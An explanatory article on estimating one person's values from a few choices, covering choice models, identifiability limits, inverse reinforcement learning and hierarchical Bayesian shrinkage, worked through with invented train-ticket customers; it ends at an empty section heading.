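# Inferring one person's values from sparse data, and the use of population data to fill the gaps

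## Guessing what one person values from a few of their choices

Economics, statistics and machine learning all study how to infer what a person values from their choices. An observer sees what someone picks and estimates how much that person cares about each thing at stake. The observer usually has very little data about any one person but a great deal about the population as a whole.

Marta, an invented customer, buys train tickets on a website that has recorded six of her purchases. Each time, the site showed her two connections to the same city, one an hour faster and 20 euros more expensive. She bought the faster ticket five times and the slower one once. The site has similarly short records for a million other customers. The company wants to predict what Marta will buy next, including kinds of ticket it has never shown her, but six purchases are too few for that. The six million purchases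 by other customers are enough to show how customers behave overall, but Marta may not be typical. A company that runs a chatbot faces the same problem when a user has chosen between two answers only a few times.

### From values to choices

A *value model* is a function that scores options or outcomes by how much a given person values them. Economists call it a utility function, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. Marta's *history* is everything the site has observed of her choices, statements or behaviour. In this example, it consists of the six tickets she bought and the six she passed over. A *choice model* is a formula that connects the two by turning a value model into probabilities of choosing each option. It uses probabilities because people do not always choose what they value more.

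The simplest value model is a weighted sum. Suppose Marta's model subtracts 0.05 from an option's score for every euro it costs and 1.5 for every hour of travel, so an hour is worth 30 euros to her. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) fitted a weighted sum to each participant in a study of who should receive a donated kidney, with eight weights for features such as a patient's years on the waiting list and number of dependent children.

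For two options the usual choice model is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, presented in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the values of the options, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in value. Suppose the fast train costs 60 euros and takes two hours, and the slow one costs 40 euros and takes three. In Marta's model, the fast train has a value of −3.0 − 3.0 = −6.0 and the slow one has a value of −2.0 − 4.5 = −6.5. The difference is 0.5, which gives a 62 per cent chance that she buys the fast ticket.

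The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The zero point of a value model is therefore arbitrary. The size of the differences matters because it represents how consistently the person chooses the better option. Doubling both of Marta's weights leaves an hour worth 30 euros but raises the 62 per cent probability to 73 per cent. Some researchers represent consistency with a separate number. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) multiply the difference in value by a noise parameter β. When β is large, the person almost always chooses the better option, and when it is near zero, each option is about equally likely.

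With more than two options the formula becomes the multinomial logit:

P(A) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C) + …)

Each option's probability now depends on the values of all the options, as the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* explains. Adding a coach that costs 20 euros and takes five hours, which Marta's model scores at −8.5, gives probabilities of 59 per cent for the fast train, 36 for the slow one and 5 for the coach. The coach reduces both trains' probabilities by the same proportion, so the odds between them stay the same. This simplifies calculation but is sometimes plainly wrong. If the third option is instead a second slow train identical to the first, the formula lowers the fast train's probability from 62 per cent to 45, although a traveller who sees no difference between the slow trains has no reason to switch.

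The Bradley–Terry model can also mispredict choices between two options. It assumes that every option has a score, so it cannot represent someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting it anyway gives the Bradley–Terry model nearest to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. If each of the three preferences above holds 70 per cent of the time, the nearest model gives all three options the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

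### How much information one choice carries

A choice between two options has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question. It carries the full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If the observer gave one of them probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a choice between two options, where p is the probability that the person picks the first, is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. If the site showed Marta a ticket that was both slower and more expensive than the alternative, she would turn it down, and her choice would give the site almost no information about what she values.

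Even when a choice is hard to predict, part of the information in it is noise. Suppose the site considers two possibilities equally likely: Marta is in a hurry and takes the fast train 90 per cent of the time, or she is thrifty and takes it 10 per cent of the time. She is then equally likely to take the fast train or not on her next trip, so her choice carries one bit of information. But in either case she makes her less usual choice one time in ten, and that randomness accounts for 0.47 bits. Only the remaining 0.53 bits help the site tell whether she is in a hurry or thrifty.

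Six choices between two options can produce at most 64 different records, too few to distinguish the thousand possible settings of a value model with three weights, each set to one of ten levels. Marta's record is even less informative because all six of her pairs offered the same trade of an hour against 20 euros. Under the choice model, only the number of fast tickets she chose matters, and that number has seven possible values. If the million other customers had faced the same pairs, they would fall into seven groups, and we would not expect everyone in a group to want the same things from a journey.

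### Three ways to use other people's records

*Complete pooling* fits one value model to everybody's data and uses it for each person. This fails for anyone who differs from the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The shared model scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user.

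*No pooling* fits each person's value model from that person's data alone, so when the history is short, one chance choice can change the estimate a lot. Marta bought the fast ticket five times out of six, which gives an estimate of 1.61 for the difference in value between the trains. If she had bought it only four times, the estimate would be 0.69. If she had bought it all six times, there would be no finite estimate, because every increase in the difference would fit her record a little better.

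*Partial pooling* estimates each person from their own data and the population's, weighted by how informative each is. It helps most when a history is short, because the population data keep a few odd choices from dominating the estimate, while a long and consistent history can still outweigh the population. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) briefly describes the usual version, in which each person has their own parameters and the model treats them as draws from a distribution with a mean and a variance. That *population distribution* is the starting guess for a new person. The pull of each person's estimate towards the population mean is called *shrinkage*. It has a simple exact formula when both the data and the population distribution are normal, but with a logistic choice model such as Marta's, a computer has to approximate it.

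Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, present partial pooling as a compromise between complete pooling and no pooling. The idea is much older than its name, and *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces it to Laplace and Gauss. The Stan tutorial suggests complete pooling as a natural first attempt, since it has the fewest parameters and predicts unseen data more robustly than no pooling does. A model of the average customer may well predict Marta's purchases better than a model built only on the six she has made.

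### Taste, preference and value

All of these methods fit choices, but a choice can reflect a passing taste, a stable preference or a value. If Marta takes the fast train one Friday because she slept badly, that is a passing taste and has little bearing on her next purchase. If she takes it whenever the same trade-off comes up, she has a stable preference. Behind that preference there may be a value, something she would want to count in situations she has never met. Perhaps she wants to be home before her children go to bed, which would matter as much for a job offer as for a ticket. A system needs to know this kind of value to act for her in new situations.

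Putting the same choice to a person twice can separate taste from preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, and they favoured the same answer in 68.0 per cent of cases. Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly" better. The latter figure is 17 cases out of 29, which chance could easily produce. The sample is small, but if the repeats are independent draws from a fixed choice model, 68 per cent agreement implies that even a perfect value model could predict at most about 80 per cent of such choices. This is because a person who picks the same answer with probability 0.8 on each occasion will make matching choices with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

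People seem steadier when the stakes are higher. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions on the kidney question. Each session showed six pairs of patients twice. Participants changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the considerations on each side were closely matched. Some of the change was probably not noise, because models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and some participants came to rely on fewer features over time.

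Most datasets record each choice once, so they measure taste and preference mixed together at one moment. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) observes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user. These datasets are even further from measuring values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

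*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but not the thing to aim at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes, however, that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices people actually face, which leaves out emergencies and other rare cases that may matter most. People also make choices that harm them, out of addiction or ignorance, and those who have long had little may stop wanting more. Lack of money can mislead too, since a customer who always buys the slow ticket may value her time highly but be unable to afford the fast one.

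### Watching without asking or acting

A system that learns by observation alone uses a person's history as it is, without asking questions or changing the situations in which the person chooses. This is the standard setup in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the learner in such work passive.

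The restriction matters because weights can be inferred only from contrasts between options. In all six of Marta's pairs, saving an hour cost 20 euros. The weights above, 0.05 for a euro and 1.5 for an hour, give the fast train an advantage of 1.5 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.5. Weights of 0.01 and 0.7 also give it 0.7 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.5. The two value models predict the same behaviour on every pair she has seen, so a thousand more purchases at 20 euros an hour would not distinguish them, even though an hour is worth 30 euros under the first and 70 under the second. On a pair where the hour costs 40 euros, the first model gives a 38 per cent chance that she buys the fast ticket and the second gives 57 per cent. A system that could choose what to show her would show her that pair, but an observer has to wait until it turns up.

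Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a learner gains by choosing the situations in which it observes an agent. Behaviour in one fixed environment generally fits infinitely many reward functions, however long the learner watches. If the learner can place the agent in any environment, a small number of well-chosen ones determine the reward function except for its zero point and unit. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from keeping the environment fixed. The proof does not carry over directly to ticket buyers, because it assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter can freely rearrange the agent's world.

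Puech and colleagues built a system that chooses which answers a tutoring chatbot shows a student. The student asks 24 questions, and for each one the system picks two of six teaching styles and the student chooses between the two answers. The system bases its picks on earlier students' sessions and on the current student's choices so far. Its picks reduced the shortfall from the best available answers by 44 to 48 per cent compared with random pairs. A language model played the students, so the result shows that the method can work on simulated preferences, but the study did not test it on real students.

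Observed choices have a clear advantage over answers to questions because they are real behaviour, but they cover a limited range of options, according to the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling*. Other people's records can widen that range. Some of the million customers will have been offered a pair at 40 euros an hour, and their purchases indicate which of the two value models is more common. Marta's own history fits both models equally well, so the site's estimate of which one describes her comes entirely from other people's choices.

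## What a person's behaviour leaves undetermined about their values

Even an unlimited record of Marta's train tickets would leave some questions about her values unanswered. A value model is *identifiable* if we could recover it from unlimited data of the kind observed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines the opposite case, in which two settings of a model produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell them apart however much of that behaviour we observe. Having only six purchases is a separate problem, which more purchases would solve.

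### Strong preference or consistent choosing

The arbitrary zero point of a value model does no harm, but its scale causes more trouble. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula divides the difference in value by a noise level, which is higher for people who choose less consistently. One traveller gives 2 points to a seat with a table and 4 to a direct connection, and chooses with noise 1. Another gives them 1 and 2 points and chooses with noise 0.5. Dividing by the noise gives 2 and 4 for both travellers, so they make every choice with the same probabilities, even though the first cares twice as much about both features and chooses with twice the noise. Knox and colleagues leave the noise level out of their basic formula because scaling the rewards has the same effect.

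Behaviour still determines the ratio between the weights, because both travellers treat a direct connection as worth two tables. That makes "30 euros an hour" a sounder statement about Marta than "1.5 points an hour". But ratios do not show how much one person cares compared with another. Jonas, another invented customer, has fitted weights double Marta's. He puts the same price on an hour but buys the fast ticket more often. He may care twice as much about both time and money, or he may care as much as she does and compare tickets more carefully. If the site gives the last seat on the fast train to the customer whose model shows the larger gain from it, Jonas gets the seat, perhaps only because he compares tickets more carefully. Averaging the two customers' weights has the same flaw, because the more consistent chooser counts for more.

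*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) separates values from consistency by requiring each person's rewards to sum to one. Both travellers above then get rewards of 1/3 and 2/3 and a consistency parameter of 6. The rule gives a unique answer by assuming that everyone cares the same amount in total, which no choice data could confirm or refute.

Consistency can also differ from one feature to another. A traveller who never notices which trains have tables will choose as if tables were worth nothing to her. For a similar problem in people who demonstrate a task to a robot, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits one set of consistency parameters to their first demonstrations and another to a later, targeted round, and assumes that their values were the same in both. Without that assumption, a feature that gained weight in the second round could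 be one the person had overlooked at first or one they had since come to care about.

### Options that nobody recorded

Tomas, an invented commuter, has taken the bus to work on each of the last 200 working days. The bus costs 2 euros. Driving would cost 8 euros and save 20 minutes. An analyst who assumes that he could have driven will conclude that he values an hour at less than 18 euros, which is right if Tomas is thrifty. But if he has no car, his record fits any value of time, including 100 euros an hour. Or he may own a car but have chosen the bus years ago and not thought about it since. These explanations predict different behaviour. Free parking might get Tomas to drive if he is thrifty, and the loan of a car might if he has none. If he takes the bus out of habit, he would probably keep taking it in either case.

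In economics, a person's *choice set* is the set of options they actually choose from. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that an analyst who does not know this set cannot infer preferences from choices in the usual way. If the set held only one option, the choice is no evidence of what the person prefers. Their method assumes only a minimum size for the set. Suppose Tomas takes the bus on 200 mornings, and always has at least two of a bus, a car and a bicycle available. The bus must be one of his two favourites, because with two options he can always avoid his least preferred. But the same option may have been missing every morning, so an analyst can learn no more from 200 mornings than from one.

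Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choice of deductible (the part of a claim they pay themselves) in car collision insurance. Some earlier estimates of risk aversion had been implausibly high. When the analysis allowed for limited choice sets, low risk aversion could explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. More than three in four households had chosen a deductible that the model could explain only if they had not considered, or could not choose, some of the deductibles on offer. Some of the apparent strong risk aversion may therefore have come from these missing options.

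Other people's records do not always help. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst who knows how often a population picks each option and which options each type of person might pick. Except in rare coincidences, the analyst can work out how common each type is if, and only if, every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. Thrifty, carless and habitual commuters all take the bus, so no such pairing exists, and the analyst could not tell how many there are of each even from a million commuters' records. The analyst could tell from records of a bus strike if the thrifty commuters cycled, the carless ones took taxis and the habitual ones drove, but would still need to know what Tomas himself did during the strike to tell which type he is.

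### Beliefs and mistakes

Suppose Marta always pays 8 euros extra for the refundable version of a 40-euro ticket. She cancels one trip in ten, so the refund option is worth 4 euros to her on average. She may dislike risk enough to pay 4 euros more than that. Or she may wrongly believe that she cancels one trip in four, which would make the option worth 10 euros. Her purchases are the same in both cases, but a system acting for her should keep buying refundable tickets in the first and point out her error in the second.

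In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this kind of example into a general argument. They describe a person using a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

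Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Whatever a person does, one can define a planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) that produces the same behaviour for every reward function. Behaviour therefore reveals nothing about the person's reward function unless the observer assumes something about their planner. A system that acts on a guess about the reward function may do badly. Whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall from the best course at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

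The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the simplest pair of values and planner that fits Marta's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits produces her behaviour in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come close to that limit. In one, Marta wants nothing and her planner lists what she does. In another, she gets a point for doing whatever she does, and her planner maximises her points. Under that second pair she never makes a mistake, because whatever she does counts as what she wanted.

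If Marta wants short journeys and pursues them fairly well, her behaviour would look the same if she wanted long journeys and reliably pursued the opposite of what she wanted. A preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite, because a program needs only a few extra characters to reverse both the values and the way the person pursues them.

The final premise is that the sensible pair, which most people would accept as a description of Marta, is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple formula. Armstrong and Mindermann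 conclude that inferring values requires *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply.

The conjecture is the weakest step. The reasons offered for it show only that the sensible pair is complex, and a very complex pair could still be the simplest way to generate behaviour as complex as a human being's. A similar argument would count against using simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, and most physicists would not accept that. But refuting the conjecture would not rule out the reversed pair, because it is only a few characters longer than the sensible pair, however simple the sensible pair turns out to be.

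Another reply is that people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and take it as evidence that humans share normative assumptions. If so, a system could use those assumptions too, which may make the problem manageable in practice. Existing methods already include some normative assumptions. For example, the Bradley–Terry model treats mistakes as random and as rarer when the difference in value is large. It therefore treats a systematic mistake as a value, and would attribute Marta's choice of refundable tickets to a dislike of risk.

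Data can help choose between assumptions that lead to different predictions. Knox and colleagues compared two models of how people judge short clips of behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards in the clip, so it favours buying a lottery ticket that wins. Their model uses *regret*, which is how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The regret model predicted real people's preferences better in a simple simulated world. They also proved that unlimited preferences that follow the regret model would recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, which the usual model cannot guarantee. Tests like this cannot settle Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their competing pairs all predict the same behaviour.

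### Situations never seen and values that change

If the site has never offered Marta a night train, her record is consistent with any value she might place on a bed on board. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that changing the rewards for events that a person's behaviour never leads to does not change anything an observer would see. A weighted sum of price and hours would give a night train a score, but only by assuming that sleep and privacy do not matter to her.

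Change over time causes a similar problem. If Marta buys fast tickets in spring and slow ones in autumn, her values may have changed, she may have less money, or the autumn purchases may be noise. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for how much the behaviour leaves undetermined. If rewards may change at every step, then for any observed behaviour and any guess at how much the person expects to gain from each situation at each moment, exactly one reward function makes the behaviour the best response to that guess. The behaviour therefore rules out none of the guesses.

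The paper narrows the choice by preferring rewards that change rarely or depend on only a few features. Assuming instead that values never change is also risky, because Keswani and colleagues found drift between sessions in their kidney study. Kops and colleagues suggest treating one person as a mixture of types that act at different times, such as a hurried Marta and a thrifty Marta, and show that such mixtures are easier to identify when choices are observed on several occasions. Other customers' records can also help. If most of them also switched to slow tickets in autumn, a common cause such as rising prices elsewhere becomes more likely than a change in Marta's values alone.

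### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the problem from single choices to sequences. It describes the person's world as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. The person tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the observer works backwards from their actions to the rewards. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists developed nearly the same mathematics independently. In both fields the standard model is a multinomial logit, like the one for train tickets, except that each action's score is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

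Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[V(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and V the value of being in a state. The discount factor β is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Planning ahead adds an ambiguity that single choices do not have. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The person's behaviour stays the same because the reward added at one step is cancelled at the next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem that, if the environment and the discount factor are known, behaviour determines the reward function except for changes of this form.

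Suppose Marta takes the same train home every evening. One reward function gives her 10 points for being at home. Another gives her 10 points for boarding the train and nothing for being at home. Ignoring discounting, both predict the same behaviour as long as the train goes to her town. If engineering works permanently divert the train to another town, only the second still gives her a reason to board.

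Researchers often choose by convention between reward functions that fit the same behaviour. A common rule sets the reward of one "anchor" action to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops an estimation method for this rule and a wider family of similar ones. Suppose the anchor action is "do nothing". Once Marta is at home she has nothing left to do, so the rule sets the reward for being there to zero and assigns all 10 points to boarding the train. If she wants to be at home, this is the wrong reward function, but nobody would notice the error until the train took her somewhere else.

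Watching Marta during the engineering works would remove this ambiguity, as varying the environment did for Amin and Singh. If she stays on the platform, boarding is not what she values. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if her planner is unknown, her behaviour in a new environment is open to as many interpretations as before.

### What other people's records can settle

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf extended inverse reinforcement learning to several people. Their model treats each person's reward function as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from everybody's behaviour. They tested it on simulated agents, with one 50-step demonstration for each reward function. It recovered better behaviour than methods that treated all demonstrations as having the same reward function, and its advantage grew as they added demonstrations. However, the simulated agents chose according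 to the formula built into the model, so the test did not address the problem of unknown planners. Later work, which *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews, sorts people into groups and gives each group its own reward function. One such study did this for students using tutoring software.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what agents would do without first choosing a formula for how they plan. Trained on the behaviour of many artificial agents in simple grid worlds, ToMnet learned to predict a new agent's moves from its past ones. It also passed a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which the observer must recognise that someone holds a false belief. But accurate prediction does not require the right account of an agent's values. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes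 Rabinowitz and colleagues' view that such a model "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure". If Tomas took the bus on the same 200 mornings, ToMnet would make the same prediction whether he was thrifty or had no car, and on an ordinary morning it would be correct.

Google Maps researchers pooled data from many people, fitting a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. This is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That is good evidence that pooled data can produce useful recommendations, but it does not show that the model recovered what any one driver values.

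Other people's records can resolve an ambiguity about something they share with the person. If Tomas's neighbour takes a tram to work, Tomas could probably have taken it too. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this idea to separate constraints that apply to everyone from individual preferences, in a simulated grid world. If one driver never enters a street, it may be closed, or she may dislike it. The street is open if other drivers use it, but if nobody does, the ambiguity remains, because a closed street and one that every driver dislikes produce the same records.

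Where people may differ, the population provides only a guess. If u₁ and u₂ are two value models for Marta, Bayes' rule gives

P(u₁ | history) / P(u₂ | history) = [P(u₁) / P(u₂)] × [P(history | u₁) / P(history | u₂)]

When both models predict Marta's history equally well, the last ratio is 1 and only the population's ratio is left. Suppose 80 per cent of the other customers value an hour at 30 euros and 20 per cent at 70, the two values that fit her purchases equally well. After six purchases, the site will calculate an 80 per cent probability that she values an hour at 30 euros, and even six thousand purchases of the same kind would not change that figure.

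Pooling data can even make a mistaken interpretation look better supported. If most customers overestimate how often they will cancel, a model that assumes their beliefs are accurate will attribute their choices to a widespread dislike of risk. Marta's refundable tickets will look like an ordinary example of that dislike, and a million more records with the same error will only increase the site's confidence in this interpretation.

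One alternative is to report every value model that fits the data instead of picking one. Economists call this partial identification, and Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions in stages and showing what each contributes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) similarly works with the whole set of reward functions that could explain the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators.

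If we saw Marta choose an unlimited number of times whether to pay 20 euros more for a ticket that saves an hour, we could establish that the fast train is ahead by 0.5 points. If we assume only that she dislikes paying more, we can conclude that an hour is worth more than 20 euros to her, but we can't set an upper limit. If we also assume that her weight on a euro is within the range found among the site's other customers, say 0.02 to 0.10, an hour is worth between 25 and 45 euros to her. If we assume that she has the average customer's weight of 0.05, an hour is worth exactly 30 euros.

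## Hierarchical Bayesian models that start from the population

Giving Marta the average customer's weight on a euro determines what an hour is worth to her, but it assumes that she is average. A *hierarchical Bayesian model*, the standard form of partial pooling, assumes only that her weights come from the same distribution as everyone else's, and it estimates that distribution from all the customers' purchases.

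### The levels of the model

The lowest level is the Bradley–Terry model, now with separate weights for each customer. The vector βᵢ lists person i's weights, one for each feature of a ticket. Marta's weights are −0.05 per euro and −1.5 per hour.

The next level describes how the weights vary across people:

βᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

Here μ is the list of average weights in the population. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much people differ on each weight and how far those differences go together. At the top, the analyst chooses a wide distribution of plausible values for μ and Σ before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then combines the levels:

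P(all βᵢ, μ, Σ | choices) ∝ P(μ, Σ) × ∏ᵢ [P(choices of i | βᵢ) × P(βᵢ | μ, Σ)]

Other customers' purchases affect the estimate of Marta's weights only through μ and Σ. If both were already known exactly, another million records from other customers would not change her estimate.

*What is in a Price?* (2025) uses this structure to estimate willingness to pay, the amount of money a feature is worth to a person, such as Marta's 30 euros for an hour. Each feature's weight has a mean and a standard deviation across the population, and each respondent has their own weight for it.

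Marketing researchers adopted these models because their data cover many people but few choices per person. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, say that supermarket data rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category. Many households never buy some of the brands. Such a household's purchases alone give no finite estimate of its preferences, just as Marta's would give none if she had bought the fast ticket all six times, and the model's estimates for these households depend largely on the population distribution.

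### How far to pull each estimate

Shrinkage is easiest to derive for numerical answers. Suppose the site asks its customers several times what they would pay to save an hour. Each answer is the customer's true value θ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the true values are normal across customers with mean μ and standard deviation τ. After n answers that average ȳ, Bayes' rule gives

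P(θ | answers) ∝ e^(−(θ − μ)² / 2τ²) × e^(−n(ȳ − θ)² / 2σ²)

The first factor comes from the population and the second from the customer's own answers. Their product is another normal distribution, with its centre at

θ̂ = (μ/τ² + nȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

This is an average of μ and ȳ in which each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Multiplying top and bottom by τ²σ²/n gives the usual form:

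θ̂ = B·ȳ + (1 − B)·μ, where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

B is the weight on the person's own average. It rises with the number of answers and the spread of the population, and falls as the answers get noisier.

Suppose the average customer would pay 30 euros to save an hour. We measure each customer's value in tens of euros above or below that average, so μ = 0, and set τ = 1 and σ = 2. Ines, an invented customer, would pay 50 euros, so her true value is 2. The last three columns of the table give the expected squared error for a randomly chosen customer under each kind of pooling.

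| Answers | B | Ines's average estimate | Error, partial pooling | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |

The site's estimate for Ines would average 34 euros after one answer, 40 after four and 48 after thirty-six. After one answer, using the population mean for everyone is four times as accurate as using each person's own answer. After thirty-six, population data adds almost nothing to a customer's own average. Partial pooling has the smallest error in every row for customers taken together, though not for every customer.

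### Estimating the population from the same records

The formula needs μ, τ and σ, which are not known in advance. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate them from everybody's data and then apply the formula as if the estimates were exact. The variation among each customer's answers gives an estimate of σ. Customers' averages vary because of both real differences and leftover noise, so their variance is τ² + σ²/n. If each customer answers four times, σ² is 4 and the averages have a variance of 2, then noise accounts for 1 and real differences for 1, so B is 0.5. If the averages had a variance of only 1.1, real differences would account for 0.1, and B would fall to 0.09. The data therefore determine how strongly the formula pulls each customer's estimate toward μ. Rossi and Allenby call this adaptive shrinkage and say that it was the original motivation for Bradley Efron and Carl Morris's empirical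 Bayes work in the 1970s.

With one answer per customer, the site could not separate noise from real differences between customers. Rossi and Allenby describe a related problem in choice data, where a hierarchical model fitted to a single observation per household may fit well either because households differ or because the model of each household's choices was too rigid. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations. They suspect that even when each household has a short history of choices, some of the variation between households that marketing studies report comes from a defect in the choice model.

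Shrinkage can reduce error even when the quantities being estimated don't come from a common population. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein considered how to estimate several quantities, each from one normally distributed measurement with the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, another rule has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. This result, called *Stein's phenomenon*, holds even if the quantities are unrelated.

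One rule of this kind, which needs at least four quantities, keeps the following fraction of each measurement's distance from the group's mean:

1 − (k − 3)s² / (sum of squared distances from the group's mean)

Here k is the number of quantities and s² is the variance of the noise in each measurement. Suppose eleven customers have each answered four times, so that s² is 1, and the squared distances of their averages from the group's mean add up to 16. The rule keeps 1 − 8/16 = 0.5 of each distance, which is an estimate of B calculated without knowing τ. It works because noise tends to make measurements more spread out than the true values, and pulling them together corrects that excess spread across the group. If the true values are very far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the rule changes little.

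Stein's guarantee applies to the total error across customers, so the estimate for any one person can get worse. After four answers, partial pooling gives Ines an expected squared error of 1.25, compared with 1 from her own answers alone, even though it lowers the total error.

Empirical Bayes also works when the population distribution has no convenient formula. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on an identity that any correct population distribution satisfies. If that distribution is the starting guess for everybody, updating each person's guess on their own data and averaging the results gives the same distribution back. A wrong distribution generally changes under this procedure, and repeating the procedure improves it.

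Suppose the site's customers are either hurried, and take the fast train 90 per cent of the time, or thrifty, and take it 10 per cent of the time. The site has a record of one ticket per customer, and 34 per cent of the tickets were fast. It first assumes that half the customers are hurried. Everyone who bought a fast ticket then has a 90 per cent probability of being hurried, and everyone else has a 10 per cent probability. The average across all customers is 37 per cent, which becomes the new estimate of the hurried share. Repeating the calculation gives 33 per cent, then 31, and the estimate settles at 30, the only share that would produce 34 per cent fast tickets. One purchase from each customer is enough to estimate the make-up of the whole group, but any single customer's type is still uncertain. Someone who bought a fast ticket has a 79 per cent probability of being hurried.

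Shen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure fits the data at least as well after each round as before it. It also reaches the true population distribution if no other distribution would produce the same data. That condition fails if every customer has only seen an hour offered at 20 euros, because such purchases cannot separate the weight on price from the weight on time. In tests on simulated data, people's product choices and measles records from 40 cities, learning the population distribution gave more accurate results than fixing it in advance.

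Empirical Bayes treats its estimate of the population as certain, whereas a full hierarchical model also accounts for the uncertainty about μ and Σ. The difference is negligible with a million customers but can be large with a dozen, because a dozen people reveal little about how much people vary.

### Sampling when the data are choices

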